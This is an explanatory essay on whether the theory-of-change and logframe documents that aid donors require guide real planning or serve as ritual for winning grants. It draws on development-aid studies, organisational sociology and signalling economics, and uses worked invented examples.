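# Theory-of-change documents: donor requirement or planning tool?

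## What is a theory of change, and how did donors come to require one?

A theory of change is a written or drawn account of how and why an organisation expects its activities to lead, step by step, to a stated result, including the assumptions behind each step. Aid agencies, charities and foundations use them to plan programmes, decide on grants and evaluate the work afterwards. The term comes from American research in the 1990s on evaluating community projects. Official aid donors began to use theories of change seriously around 2010. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, made them customary in the nonprofit AI safety work that its donors fund.

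Advocates say that writing a theory of change forces an organisation to state beliefs it would otherwise leave unexamined, so that someone can check them and change the plan. Critics in development aid and philanthropy say that many organisations write the document to get through grant review and then work as they did before. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because people use "theory of change" for several different things, and it looks much like the older planning forms it developed from.

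### One programme in three forms

In an invented example, a donor hopes to reduce violence in a district where quarrels over land and debt often end in injuries. The donor pays to train 200 police officers to mediate, which means hearing both sides, calming them and getting an agreement.

A logic model is a diagram that sets out a programme's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes in a row. For the police programme it might run:

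Money and trainers → ten courses in mediation → 200 officers with new skills → officers settle quarrels early → less violence

Anyone can follow the diagram. It shows what the donor will pay for and what the donor hopes to achieve, but the arrows don't explain why the first should lead to the second.

The logframe, short for logical framework, is a table that aid donors have long required. *The Logical Framework* (MacArthur, 1993) describes the original layout, which has four levels of result, from inputs at the bottom to the highest objective at the top. For each level, the planner fills in four columns: a summary, an indicator that an outsider could measure, the source of the data, and the outside conditions on which success at that level depends.

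| Level | Summary | Indicator | Source of the data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Less violence in the district | Injuries from assault fall by a fifth in three years | Hospital records | No armed group moves into the district |
| Purpose | Officers settle quarrels before they turn violent | 500 settlements a year | Station logbooks | Residents bring their quarrels to the police |
| Outputs | 200 officers able to mediate | 200 officers pass a practical test | Examiners' reports | Officers stay in the district after the course |
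| Inputs | Money, trainers, a hall | Spending against budget | Project accounts | The interior ministry releases officers from duty |

The assumptions in the right-hand column depend on who writes the logframe. As MacArthur points out, no logframe is neutral. A donor lists the ministry's cooperation as an assumption because the donor cannot control it. The ministry would list the donor's payments, and a shopkeeper in the district might list the conduct of both.

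A theory of change covers much the same ground but emphasizes the reasons. *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel, 2012) reports a formula that the aid charity CARE International gave the staff of 19 peacebuilding projects: "If we take x action, then y change will result, because…". Applied to the police, the formula might say that if officers learn to mediate, they will step into quarrels earlier, because they now hold back for lack of skill. If they step in early and treat people fairly, residents will bring quarrels to them, because residents now stay away for fear of rough handling. If residents do so, injuries will fall, because most of them come from quarrels that go on for weeks before anyone draws a knife.

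Every "because" in that passage could be false. Written out, the assumptions look like this:

- Officers hold back for lack of skill. If they hold back because one side has paid them, a course in mediation will change nothing.
- Station commanders want mediation. An officer whose promotion depends on arrests has every reason to go on making them.
- Residents will notice the change and trust it, including residents whom the police have beaten.
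- Private quarrels cause most of the violence. If gangs cause it, or the police themselves, the programme has the wrong target.
- Nobody already does the job better. Where village elders settle land disputes, police mediators may weaken them.

Before paying for any courses, the donor could spend a few weeks on hospital records and some interviews to find out whether private quarrels cause most of the injuries.

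In a logframe, the statement that residents bring their quarrels to the police goes in the assumptions column and counts as an outside influence. If residents stay away, the manager can report that an assumption failed. Several of Vogel's interviewees had seen the column become a place for whatever was too hard to deal with; her crude example is the assumption that policymakers will read the research. In a theory of change, planners have to explain the residents' behaviour, and perhaps the programme should try to influence it.

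The difference is one of emphasis, though, and you can't tell from a document's label which kind it is. Stein and Valters (2012), in *Understanding 'Theory of Change' in International Development*, found that many organisations are more comfortable with a plain "if… then" statement. One they quote goes from constructive engagement among stakeholders to better flow of information to a shift in policy. It has no "because", so it is a logic model in sentence form. A carefully written logframe can contain more theory than that. Canada's aid agency, in a 1980 guide that MacArthur summarises, treated the links between the levels as a chain of hypotheses that grow less certain toward the top. Turning inputs into outputs is mostly a matter of management, but whether the purpose then serves the goal probably depends more on outside events than on the project.

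### From USAID's table to the theory of change

In the late 1960s, staff at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) wanted a systematic way to compare what a project had done with what its planners had intended. A consulting firm, Practical Concepts Incorporated, designed the four-by-four table for them. According to MacArthur, USAID required it for technical assistance projects from 1971 and used it for all foreign assistance projects from 1974, when the Canadian agency also introduced it. The German agency GTZ followed in 1983 with its own method, ZOPP, in which planners analyse the people involved and the core problem before filling in a matrix. GTZ made ZOPP compulsory in 1986. Britain's Overseas Development Administration made the logframe a mandatory part of final project submissions in 1985.

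The World Bank notably held out against the logframe. It accepted the logic of a hierarchy of objectives but was wary of a formula that could become an intellectual straitjacket. Elsewhere, planning became the logframe's main function. USAID had wanted it for evaluation, but officials soon found that having to name a project's purpose in advance improved planning. People also complained early on about how staff filled it in.

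The theory of change also began with evaluators. In the 1990s the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, ran a roundtable on community initiatives, programmes that tried to change many things in a neighbourhood at once. Evaluators found these programmes very hard to assess. Carol Weiss, an evaluation scholar on the roundtable's steering committee, argued in 1995 that this was because the people who designed them had seldom spelled out how the change would unfold and paid little attention to the early and middle steps. She described a theory of change as "a theory of how and why an initiative works" (quoted in Stein and Valters). She proposed writing down the expected sequence and then tracking whether each step occurred. If violence in the police district does not fall, an evaluator can use this record to tell whether the officers never mediated, or mediated and made no difference.

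Weiss saw that an organisation that has to publish its theory reveals its strategy along with its assumptions, and this remains a difficulty with theory-of-change documents. Stein and Valters take up her point, noting that candour about power may alienate partners, endanger staff or lose an organisation its access to a country. The donor in the invented district may well suspect that station commanders take bribes, but it would be unwise to say so in a document that the interior ministry will read.

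In the late 1990s the firm ActKnowledge joined with the Aspen Institute to offer this kind of evaluation as a service, and a practical guide that the institute published in 2005 became the best-known manual. Vogel also traces the approach to people working for social change in poor countries, who since the 1960s had urged one another to reflect together on their theories of development. She thinks these two origins may explain why the approach appealed to both donor agencies and small civil society groups. The two origins also help to explain why the agencies and the groups meant different things by it.

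DFID, then the British aid ministry, began to work formally with theories of change in 2010. Vogel names three pressures behind their wider spread: a demand for proof of results, a growing sense that development work is complex and unpredictable, and a wish to let recipient countries lead. She acknowledges a tension between the first two, since funders want assurance but unpredictable work requires room to change course. Stein and Valters attribute the spread largely to the demands of key funders. DFID, for instance, required the research consortia it funded to use theories of change in thinking, planning and evaluation. According to Valters's *Theories of Change* (2015), asking a colleague "What is your theory of change for that?" had become standard etiquette in development meetings by the middle of the decade.

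### What the advocates promised

DFID commissioned Vogel's review to learn how others were using the approach and to make its own practice more consistent. She interviewed 40 people in 25 organisations: nine donor agencies, seven international charities, and nine research and training bodies. Her central idea from the interviews is that assumptions work as unspoken rules of thumb, and that once people state them, even the obvious ones, colleagues can check and dispute them and improve the programme. Interviewees expected the approach to help them understand local conditions better, move away from generic designs and adjust more readily when circumstances changed.

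A DFID road project in the Democratic Republic of Congo illustrates how the approach was meant to be used. The team examined how building a road was supposed to bring development, and found that the result depended partly on regional strategies run by other organisations and on information nobody yet had. The team therefore added a rapid-response research and evaluation component to the design, to inform decisions as conditions changed. Examining the assumptions changed the plan on paper, but Vogel does not report how the project fared.

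That limit applies to her review generally. She found her organisations through an email survey, recommendations and people who put themselves forward, methods likely to reach enthusiasts. She lists benefits that people expected, and writes that it was "too early to tell" whether programmes were realising them. All her interviewees worried about staff time.

Contributors felt most strongly that if donors prescribed the theory of change, it would quickly become a compliance exercise and lose much of its value. Most preferred to keep a mandatory logframe for monitoring performance separate from a voluntary theory of change for thinking. An agricultural research programme on water and food, working in six river basins, had already run into this problem. Its project teams built and shared their theories in successful workshops. But when the programme turned those theories into logic models to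 meet contractual requirements, the teams began to see them as promises of results they could not deliver. A demand for outcome targets made the teams more nervous, and the diagrams grew so complicated that they were nearly useless for reflection. The central staff then dropped the rule that targets were due within six months. About a year into the work, they helped the teams cut each model back to its core, after which the teams found it very helpful to agree on targets.

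This is a single case from the programme's own experience, but it is informative because the theories hardly changed at first, even though somebody else would now use them differently.

Stein and Valters started from 246 documents and reviewed 48 that gave guidance on theories of change or discussed them at length. Nearly all treat assumptions as central, but the literature leaves unclear how far or how an organisation should test them, and whether identifying them is enough. Only a minority discuss evidence in any depth. An assumption is something people take as true without proof, so a group can list its assumptions as instructed and leave them all unproven. Stein and Valters also worry that people will reveal only the assumptions they are comfortable defending.

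### The document and the habit

Vogel calls theory of change thinking "a habit not a product", though elsewhere she accepts that it is both. Her contributors wanted people to ask, at the start of a programme and again at each review, what they had learned and what no longer held true, with the diagram as a by-product. Duncan Green of Oxfam, whom Stein and Valters cite, suggested that it might be better to throw the diagram away once complete, before its complexity frightens newcomers.

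Stein and Valters place uses of the term on a spectrum. At one end, it means a technical planning tool, usually an enlarged version of the logframe's assumptions column. In the middle, it means a less formal way of thinking about how a project should work. At the other end, it means what they call political literacy, an understanding of how change happens in a place that lets staff respond to unforeseen events. Valters later distinguished in a similar way between theory of change as a way of talking, a tool and an approach. He saw the most promise in the approach, and described as a common problem the formal document that an organisation completes at the start of a project and then doesn't use.

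Critics and defenders can therefore easily end up arguing about different things. A critic points to an outdated diagram, and a defender replies that the people who drew it never did any real theory of change thinking. Both may be right, but if only the good cases count as theory of change, no evidence could ever weigh against it. The distinction also matters in practice for funders, who can demand a document, set a deadline for it and file it, but cannot demand a habit of mind. The document is weak evidence of that habit, since a consultant who has never visited the district could write a persuasive theory of change for the police programme in an afternoon.

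Stein and Valters describe the resulting tension between a process that an organisation chooses and one that a donor imposes. When writers have to use the theory to "sell" a programme, they may put what the donor requires or finds politically agreeable ahead of their own concerns and the needs of the people the programme serves.

### What official donors ask for now

In 2020, after those reviews, Britain merged DFID into its foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). In 2025, the United States closed USAID, where the logframe began.

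FCDO's *Programme Operating Framework* (April 2026) separates binding rules from principles that guide staff judgement. Under the rules, every programme must have an approved business case before it starts, and staff need approval for an addendum to make a material change to its design. Staff set out the expected outputs and outcomes at the approval stage, then measure them in a results framework and check progress at annual reviews. Projects under £250,000 go through lighter approvals and reviews. The principles include checking assumptions with local leaders and being ready to change course or close a programme if success no longer seems achievable.

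A business case can contain a theory of change, and some DFID staff told Vogel that they treated the business case as one from the start. In the first stage, they analysed the setting, the people in it and the possible routes to a result before comparing options for what to fund.

Officials still use the term and sometimes update these documents. In a letter to the UK's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, Dyer (2025) writes that the theory of change for an economic cooperation programme with India, which dates from 2023, was updated after the elections in both countries. Elections prompted this update, whereas advocates promise that plans will be reopened when evidence shows that one of their steps does not hold.

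## What would show that the document is a ritual and not a plan?

A theory of change that staff consult every week can look the same on paper as one they open only when a review is due. Knowing what else the document might be for helps to tell them apart. Long before donors asked for theories of change, sociologists argued that organisations often adopt formal plans and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them.

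### The argument from legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why formal structure, meaning an organisation's offices, programmes, written goals and policies, was so popular when it seemed to do little to coordinate work. Researchers who studied organisations from the inside kept finding that staff broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made evaluations too vague to guide anyone. These findings cast doubt on the standard view, which goes back to Max Weber, that formal structure spreads because it is the best way to coordinate complicated work.

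Meyer and Rowan's explanation was legitimacy. People in modern societies share ideas about what a responsible organisation should have, such as a personnel department, a safety policy or a research unit. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown that they improve the work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures finds it easier to get loans, donations and trust, and one that leaves them out may look negligent. Their example of econometric analysis comes close to a theory of change. The analysis makes a firm's plans more credible to investors even if nobody reads, understands or believes it. If the plans fail, managers can point to it as evidence that they decided prudently.

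Outsiders' expectations are general and may not fit an organisation's particular work. A mandated curriculum may not suit the students in a given class, for example, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. An organisation that refuses to conform loses support. If it admits that its official structure doesn't fit the work, it damages its standing, and if it promises reform, it concedes that the present structure is inadequate. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations can escape these problems by decoupling, or keeping a gap between what they formally adopt and what they do day to day. Managers state goals vaguely, let professionals settle practical matters informally, and avoid collecting figures that would expose the gap.

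Outsiders such as boards, accreditors and government agencies tend to cooperate in this by accepting credentials and stated goals at face value, since inspection implies distrust and lowers morale. A funder who files a theory of change without checking it therefore takes part in the ritual as much as the grantee does, though neither has to be lying. Meyer and Rowan think that people who trust one another's good faith often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right, and they call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective in the long run.

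They expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge results. An education, for example, is much harder for a buyer to inspect than a car. Police mediation, research and advocacy are probably closer to education in this respect. The paper is theoretical, so it offers propositions and suggests ways to test them but doesn't measure how common decoupling is. Later surveys of nonprofits have tried to measure this.

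In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, describes how auditing spread in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, moving beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He traces the growth to political demands for accountability. He worries that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work and leave the work itself largely unexamined. An auditor of the invented police programme could confirm that it has a theory of change, with assumptions and a review date, without meeting a police officer.

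### A farming project in western India

*Is Good Policy Unimplementable?* (Mosse, 2004) gives an unusually close account of such a gap in aid. David Mosse, an anthropologist, spent more than twelve years as a consultant to the project he describes, which Britain funded and an Indian fertiliser cooperative ran. It began in 1992 in villages of the Bhil, a tribal people in three western states. The official design rested on the causal claim that programmes would suit poor farmers better and last longer if the farmers set the priorities and judged the technology themselves.

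The design was very good at winning support. It helped British officials answer public criticism of the aid programme, and advisers from different disciplines could each interpret "participation" their own way. The cooperative had little to gain from selling fertiliser to people who could hardly afford it, but it wanted the prestige of an international project and better relations with the government, which allocated fertiliser quotas. Mosse concludes that project designs mainly serve "to legitimize rather than to orientate practice".

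In his account, budget categories, targets and approval procedures had much more influence on the daily work. Farmers cared most about soil fertility, fodder and irrigation water. Yet the village planning exercises always led to earthworks against soil erosion, which met numerical targets, used up the budget and gave villagers paid work in the off-season. Villagers learned to ask for what the project could easily deliver. Staff who spent a long time finding out what women wanted appeared to be underperforming. Meanwhile, visiting donors and officials praised the project for its participatory methods.

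In 1995 the mid-term evaluators broke with this view and complained of too much participation and too little impact. The donor's review team then told the project to revise its logframe, changing its purpose from a participatory approach to sustainable improvements in livelihoods. According to Mosse, the team asked for a change in the theory and not in the work. Consultants, including Mosse, later studied the project's impact and found that villagers thought it had helped them considerably. Around 1998 the donor moved to a second phase worth £25 million.

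This is one project, described by someone who helped build the official story and calls his own account an "interested interpretation". REF's *Influencing development aid policy and practice*, a case study prepared for Britain's assessment of university research, describes his main finding as important "although controversial". Mosse writes that there is "no suggestion of duplicity" by his colleagues, because he shared their habit of seeing events through the official model. He also insists that policy matters, since without it the money would never have reached the Bhil villages.

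Mosse was writing about logframes and policies on participation. Valters (2013) applies the idea to theories of change in *Can theories of change reflect the realities of international development?* He suggests that when donors demand theories of change, the grand narratives in them may act as "mobilising metaphors", from which a reader learns more about relations between donor and recipient than about the programme.

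### Two uses of one document

The Indian project's design did have a use, because it brought in the money. A document has planning use if it affects what the grantee does, and selection use if it affects whom the funder pays. A document can have either use without the other, as four versions of the police programme illustrate.

| | It affects the donor's choice | It does not affect the donor's choice |
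|---|---|---|
| **It affects the work** | The donor picks a bid for its careful theory. The team then checks the theory against hospital records, finds that gangs cause most injuries, and redesigns the programme. | The donor picks the trainers for their record. They write a theory for themselves, and it leads them to avoid stations where commanders reward arrests. |
| **It does not affect the work** | A consultant's persuasive theory wins the grant. The trainers give the ten courses they had always meant to give. | The donor has already picked the trainers and asks for a theory to complete the file. Nobody opens it again. |

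A document is a ritual if an organisation produces it because others expect it and it has no planning use, so both cases in the bottom row qualify. The consultant's theory is the easier of the two to mistake for a working plan, because the applicant took trouble over it, the donor read it closely, and both can truthfully say that it mattered. The Indian project's design seems to belong in the same cell.

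Evidence about grant decisions therefore can't settle whether a document guides the work. Meyer and Rowan suggested an experiment to test whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. A foundation could similarly give reviewers the same proposals with and without a theory of change and compare their scores. A large difference would show that the document influences selection, but not whether anyone uses it for planning.

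### How a funder can select well with a document that changes nothing

Economists have a model for the case where a document helps the funder choose but has no effect on the work. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Education can help these employers choose even if it adds nothing to productivity, provided that the more productive applicants need less money, time or mental strain to acquire it.

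In an invented example of this idea, a foundation has 50 grants to give and 100 applicants, half of them able and half weak. It can't tell which are which, so it considers only those who submit a convincing theory of change. Every applicant would spend up to 40 hours to get a grant. An able applicant, who already understands the problem, can write a convincing document in 10 hours, while a weak one needs 60.

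- An able applicant who writes the document gains 40 − 10 = 30 hours' worth.
- A weak applicant who writes it loses 60 − 40 = 20 hours' worth.

Only the able apply, and the foundation funds all 50 of them. Now suppose a good template cuts the writing time to 5 hours for the able and 10 for the weak. A hired consultant or drafting software could have the same effect. If everyone writes the document, the foundation receives 100 convincing theories and has to choose at random. Each applicant then has an even chance of a grant, so applying is worth 20 hours of work on average, which is still more than anyone has to spend writing. Everyone therefore applies, and the foundation learns nothing from the documents. About half the grants now go to weak applicants, and the total time spent writing has risen from 500 hours to 750.

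Weak applicants still pay twice as much as able ones after the change, but a difference in cost is not enough. The reward also has to lie between the two costs. The reward of 40 lay between the old costs of 10 and 60, but it is above both of the new costs, 5 and 10.

Spence's own example works the same way. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive will stay out if *y*\* is greater than 1, and the more productive will get the education if *y*\*/2 is less than 1, so the threshold separates the groups whenever it lies between 1 and 2. Hiring then keeps confirming the employer's belief, because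 the educated workers are in fact more productive.

You would expect selection alone to produce a correlation between good theories of change and good results. At both sets of costs in the invented example, able applicants would do the same work with or without the document. A foundation's staff could easily misread such a correlation as evidence that writing a theory improves the work.

The foundation could make the document informative again by demanding five times as much analysis, which would take able applicants 25 hours and weak ones 50. That would keep weak applicants out, but able applicants once needed only 10 hours to prove the same thing. Alternatively, the foundation could learn more about the applicants directly. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who have some information of their own, and finds that some able workers skip the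 signal because better-informed employers hire them anyway. A funder who knows a field well may likewise need the document less.

### Five tests

To find planning use, an outsider has to look at what happens between the document and the work. Five questions help:

1. Timing: did the organisation write the document before it chose its activities?
2. Authorship: did the people who do the work write it?
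3. Consultation: do they read it between funding deadlines?
4. Revision: do they change it without a funder's prompting?
5. Consequence: when one of its links fails, do they change or stop the work?

Dated drafts and budgets help an outsider check timing, and a file's version history helps them check revision. To check the other signs, they will usually need to talk to staff, preferably including some who don't write grant applications. Asking a trainer what would convince her that the police programme was failing may reveal more than asking whether she has read the theory of change.

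The Indian project is a useful test case because Mosse describes it over a long period. The evidence on timing is mixed. The original design came before the fieldwork, but Mosse says of his later work as a consultant that the thinking "did not precede or direct action but followed it". The evidence on authorship is clearer, since donor staff and consultants dominated the design and nobody openly asked the cooperative what it wanted from the project.

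The test of consultation is whether someone reads the document before making a decision it could affect. Staff and consultants referred to the project's model regularly, in workshops and on review visits, but mostly to interpret finished work for an audience, which does not count. The project plainly fails the test of revision, because the donor's review team prompted the new logframe.

It also does badly on consequence. The first step in the design depended on villagers, including the poorest, being able to say what they needed. Early on, Mosse and his colleagues found that local elites controlled the planning exercises and that women and other marginal people had little part in them. Despite this failure, the exercises became more routine over the following years, and the range of activities narrowed.

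Some of these tests deserve more weight than others. Authorship is probably the weakest, since a hired writer can accurately record what a team believes, and a team can write its own sales pitch. Timing and revision are easier to check but also easier to fake, especially once grantees know that funders look at them. An organisation can schedule a yearly update that changes only the wording. The test of consequence comes closest to observing whether the document is used for planning. But staff may change course because of something they saw in the field and correct the document afterwards, so an investigator should ask which change came first.

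### When unchanged work is innocent

The consequence test also works only if some part of the plan fails. Suppose the police donor checks the hospital records and finds that private quarrels do cause most injuries. Officers mediate, residents trust them, and violence falls. The programme then looks the same in its third year as in its first, because the plan was right.

Unchanged work is much stronger evidence of a ritual when a link in the theory has visibly failed, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that 60 of every 100 organisations with working plans go two years without changing their work, because no link fails. Suppose that 95 of every 100 with ritual documents do the same, and the other five change for unrelated reasons. An observer who starts with even odds and finds unchanged work should raise the chance of a ritual only to 95 in 155, or about 61 percent. Among organisations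 where a link has visibly failed, suppose instead that 10 of every 100 with working plans carry on regardless, against 90 of every 100 with ritual documents. Unchanged work then raises the chance of a ritual to 90 percent.

A theory of change written late can still be accurate, even if nobody plans with it. A mediator with ten years' experience may write her first one because a funder wants it, and correctly describe how she settles disputes. The document fails the timing test and may never affect her work, but an evaluator could still learn from it and a successor could train with it.

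Someone writing an account afterwards may get the results right and the causes wrong. Villagers in the Indian project benefited from better seed, cheap credit and wages. In the official model, participation produced such gains. Mosse thinks efficient delivery from above and the cooperative's patronage contributed a lot, but the impact studies could not distinguish their effects from those of farmers' control. A donor who copied the participatory method elsewhere might therefore have missed what produced the gains.

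A mismatch between the document and the work doesn't mean that a funder should force the work to match. In the project's second phase, the donor stated its model more clearly and set up a separate trust to reduce the cooperative's influence, while asking the project to quadruple its operations. According to Mosse, the first effects were disastrous. Managers and staff fought to regain control and security, and the new arrangement disrupted the informal relationships the project had relied on to get things done.

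## How did aid organisations use the logframe their donors required?

Mosse had inside knowledge of one project. Most of the evidence on other organisations comes from researchers who asked staff how they used the logframe. Donors had required logframes for decades before they turned to theories of change.

Sida, the Swedish aid agency, commissioned a review to inform its new rules on how the Swedish charities it funded should report their results. The review came from INTRAC, a British research and training centre for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). In *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach*, Bakewell and Garbutt (2005) examined how organisations used logframes and what they thought of them. They circulated a questionnaire and posted it on INTRAC's website, and 18 organisations replied, including donors, consultancies and NGOs in rich and poor countries. They also interviewed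 some of the respondents and a few other people by telephone, and reviewed the literature.

Bakewell and Garbutt promised anonymity to get candid answers. They interviewed only one or two people in each organisation, all at headquarters. Of the 19 organisations they list as consulted, just two, in Chennai and Johannesburg, are outside Europe and Canada. Sida had allowed at most 120 hours for the whole study. People with strong feelings about logframes probably answered more readily than others, and the review seldom gives the number of respondents who reported a given practice. It is therefore a good source on what some organisations did and why, but it can't reliably show how common those practices were.

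### Three ways to meet the requirement

Bakewell and Garbutt describe three roles that an NGO can play between its donor and the people doing the work. An NGO may play different roles in different projects, depending on how much it believes in the logframe and on the abilities of the local partners it works through.

As a facilitator, the NGO brings everyone concerned into one planning process. For the invented police programme, it would invite officers, commanders, residents and village elders to agree on what causes the violence and what to do about it, then summarise their plan in a logframe. Manuals recommend this, but it takes a great deal of work. One NGO took two years to produce the logframe for a water project. A respondent thought that quick workshops could not replace years of building agreement, and that they risked bringing in local elites instead of the poor. The donor's staff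 may take part too, but they have little power to change their government's policies, so the other participants have to negotiate with a party that will not change its position.

A logframe that took so long to negotiate is also hard to change. Some NGOs found that nobody would reopen it for fear of undoing the agreement. The method that gives the most people a say can therefore leave them unable to adapt the plan.

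An NGO acting as a translator plans in its own way and then rewrites the result in the donor's format. Donors use different versions of the form, so some translation is unavoidable. One organisation at first involved staff, trainers, consultants and partners, but struggled to turn their work into a proposal. It now consults them early and prepares the logframe in the office. Another limited participation so that the donor would not see too much internal detail. One respondent who could do this rewriting thought donors had probably missed innovative work by people who could not present it in a table.

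An NGO acting as a buffer keeps the logframe out of field work altogether. Staff rework a project to fit the donor's priorities and add the current buzzwords. Once the money arrives, communities monitor the work in their own way, and office staff turn the findings into donor reports. This is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. Some project managers openly said that they managed logframes but did not accept them as a way of managing projects.

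A translator may plan carefully and still have a logframe that is a ritual document, because its staff follow a different plan. So a donor who finds that nobody has opened the logframe since the grant can't conclude that the organisation had no plan.

The three roles closely match three sample answers in the questionnaire to a question about how organisations develop their logframes, so Bakewell and Garbutt may have had the categories in mind from the start. They do not count how many NGOs fit each one.

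### After the grant

Managers are supposed to use a logframe throughout a project, first to plan the work and then to monitor and evaluate it. In most cases Bakewell and Garbutt came across, people used it explicitly only at the planning stage. DFID was an exception because it routinely compared a project's progress with its logframe.

The rules generally allowed organisations to revise the logframe, or at least its outputs, but they rarely did. One donor's representative claimed to encourage NGOs to review their logframes, but also thought that a well-designed one would not need changing. Another respondent said that such documents became important again only when headquarters or the donor wanted to see them.

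One case of form-filling involved an international NGO rather than an official donor. The NGO's Latin American office drew up a complicated set of indicators and sent it to partners as a spreadsheet. Each partner had to pick out the indicators to which its work contributed. Some partners simply hired consultants to fill in the forms, correctly guessing that it hardly mattered because the NGO would never manage to process so much information. The office later chose a very small set of indicators without telling the partners, and its staff now take the information from reports that the partners already write.

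A partner organisation in Central America had the opposite problem. Its logframe included a new building to expand a business with a social purpose. Even after it became clear that the business was losing money, the partner felt bound to put up the building. Eventually its staff begged the NGO for permission to postpone it.

Critics of the logframe often complain both that people ignore it and that people follow it too closely, but these are different faults. The consultants' forms were ritual documents because they had no effect on anyone's work. The Central American logframe had planning use, but its strong effect on the work was harmful because the partner treated a forecast as a promise. A donor that responds to the first problem by enforcing the document more strictly will probably make the second one worse.

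### How a logframe goes wrong

In *Logical Frameworks*, Des Gasper (2000), of the Institute of Social Studies in The Hague, looked for the causes of both faults. He drew on aid agencies' own reviews, published studies and exchanges with people who had used the method. From these he can describe recurring faults, but he has no figures on how often they occur.

He credits the logframe with separating means from ends. Officials at the British aid ministry, for instance, came across project objectives such as sending three fisheries experts to a country to promote fishery development. The experts are an input and better fisheries are the purpose, but the objective omits what the experts were supposed to do there. The logframe requires a separate line for each of these, so anyone filling it in will notice the gap.

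That benefit depends on filling in the table early, but Gasper found that officials typically used it to summarise projects they had already designed. Suppose the police donor has hired the trainers and booked the ten courses before anyone fills in the table. An official enters the trainers under inputs and 200 trained officers under outputs, then looks for a purpose and a goal that trained officers might serve. The finished table looks like a chain of reasoning, although nobody reasoned that way, and a weak link found at this stage is unlikely to change the design. Gasper calls this habit "box-filling", which means entering information that sounds relevant without checking whether one level would lead to the next.

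The assumptions column was the most neglected. Planners usually came to it last, tired from working out indicators, and some wrote only "proper implementation" or left it blank. Gasper thinks fatigue is a minor cause, and points out that a serious look at the assumptions can threaten a project's timetable and the jobs that depend on it. One of Bakewell and Garbutt's respondents called this column the most important part of the table but said people filled it in for the sake of completeness. Bakewell and Garbutt add that a thorough analysis of risks might undermine the whole argument and, with it, the chance of funding.

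Indicators can also mislead when outside forces affect them much more than the project does. A USAID project in Jamaica, which aimed to improve national planning for jobs and skills, measured its goal by the national rates of unemployment and underemployment, so it could appear to succeed or fail whatever its staff did. Gasper would have compared the people the project dealt with to similar people it didn't.

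Once completed, the table tends to stay the same. Gasper (1999), in *Evaluating the "Logical Framework Approach"*, had already coined the word "lock-frame" for this, and he attributes it to a lack of trust. A funder who doubts a grantee wants something to enforce, but can seldom show whether a project has affected its higher goals. It therefore holds the grantee to the inputs, activities and outputs, which are easy to check but are often the parts that staff most need to change as they learn. In the police programme, the donor could easily insist on ten courses and 200 certificates. A trainer who discovered after the third course that station commanders were the real obstacle would have to ask permission to work with them instead.

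Staff of GTZ, the German agency, described further reasons for leaving plans unchanged. People feared that changing a plan would look like admitting a mistake, felt tied to their partners, and wanted to avoid the work of seeking new approvals and receiving new appraisal missions. After more than a decade, GTZ officially reduced ZOPP, its own planning method, to one tool among many.

Donors who defended the logframe often blamed its problems on poor training. They told Bakewell and Garbutt that training had helped larger NGOs produce good logframes, while smaller ones still struggled. Poor training plausibly explains why many logframes are illogical, since people can learn to tell an output from a purpose. It explains late completion and rigidity much less well, because an official who fills in the form at the last minute or a partner who is afraid to change it may already understand it.

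Gasper replies that any plan to introduce the logframe assumes the agency can supply the training, time, skill and commitment that the method requires. If it can't, it should reconsider the plan. Sida's experience in the 1990s supports him. The agency introduced the logframe into its projects abroad before its staff had mastered it or used it for their own internal work. One person asked Sida's reviewers, "Is it really right to demand that others do something one cannot do oneself?" Introducing it this way seriously disrupted cooperation in some cases.

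Training may also change which organisations win grants without changing how they work. According to Bakewell and Garbutt, the local NGOs that repeatedly got foreign money were those that had learned to present their thinking in a logframe.

### What users valued

Many of Bakewell and Garbutt's respondents liked the logframe because it made them think through how their activities would lead to the result they wanted. An NGO respondent said it stopped "woolly thinking", and a donor said it cut down on long, unclear project documents. On an Oxfam blog, a former British aid official recalls a three-day course meant to help the ministry's Pacific team think rigorously about how change happens and to give them a shared idea of good design. In Devex's *Sounding off on logframes*, aid workers who wrote to the news site found the logframe useful for thinking about objectives, budgets and who would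 do what, though some warned against relying on it alone.

These accounts are evidence against the charge that the logframe is only paperwork. If writing one leads a team to drop a weak activity, it has helped with planning even if nobody opens it again. The accounts are not evidence against the complaint that organisations fail to revise it. They are also the users' own impressions, and none of them compared projects planned with a logframe to similar ones planned without it.

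Gasper reports that in the 1990s, social specialists working with the British aid ministry used the logframe's assumptions column to question project designs. Engineers and economists had previously been able to brush the specialists' concerns aside, but now somebody had to state on the form what a project assumed about the people it was supposed to help. The requirement helped the specialists by giving them an official reason to speak.

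Managers who oversaw many projects valued having each one summarised in the same way, because it helped them compare proposals and follow progress. Bakewell and Garbutt's respondents suggested that people closer to the field were less convinced. Some managers liked receiving logframes from their partners but resented their own donor for demanding them. One Swedish NGO conceded that Sida's rules were quite relaxed, but it still required logframes from its partners because it saw no other way to manage its grants.

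Funders have a reasonable need to compare projects, so they keep asking for logframes. But a manager can make these comparisons even if nobody in the field has read the logframes.

Whether people use a logframe when nobody requires it is a better guide to its value for them than what they say about it. One organisation that helped local NGOs prepare logframes said that those NGOs never used them voluntarily. An international NGO left its staff free to use the method, and most didn't. Gasper reports that use of ZOPP typically ended when the donor's money and foreign staff left. However, a grantmaking NGO that received only a minority of its income from donors used the logframe for all its projects. It was also a funder and had many grants to compare.

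### Following the money to South Africa

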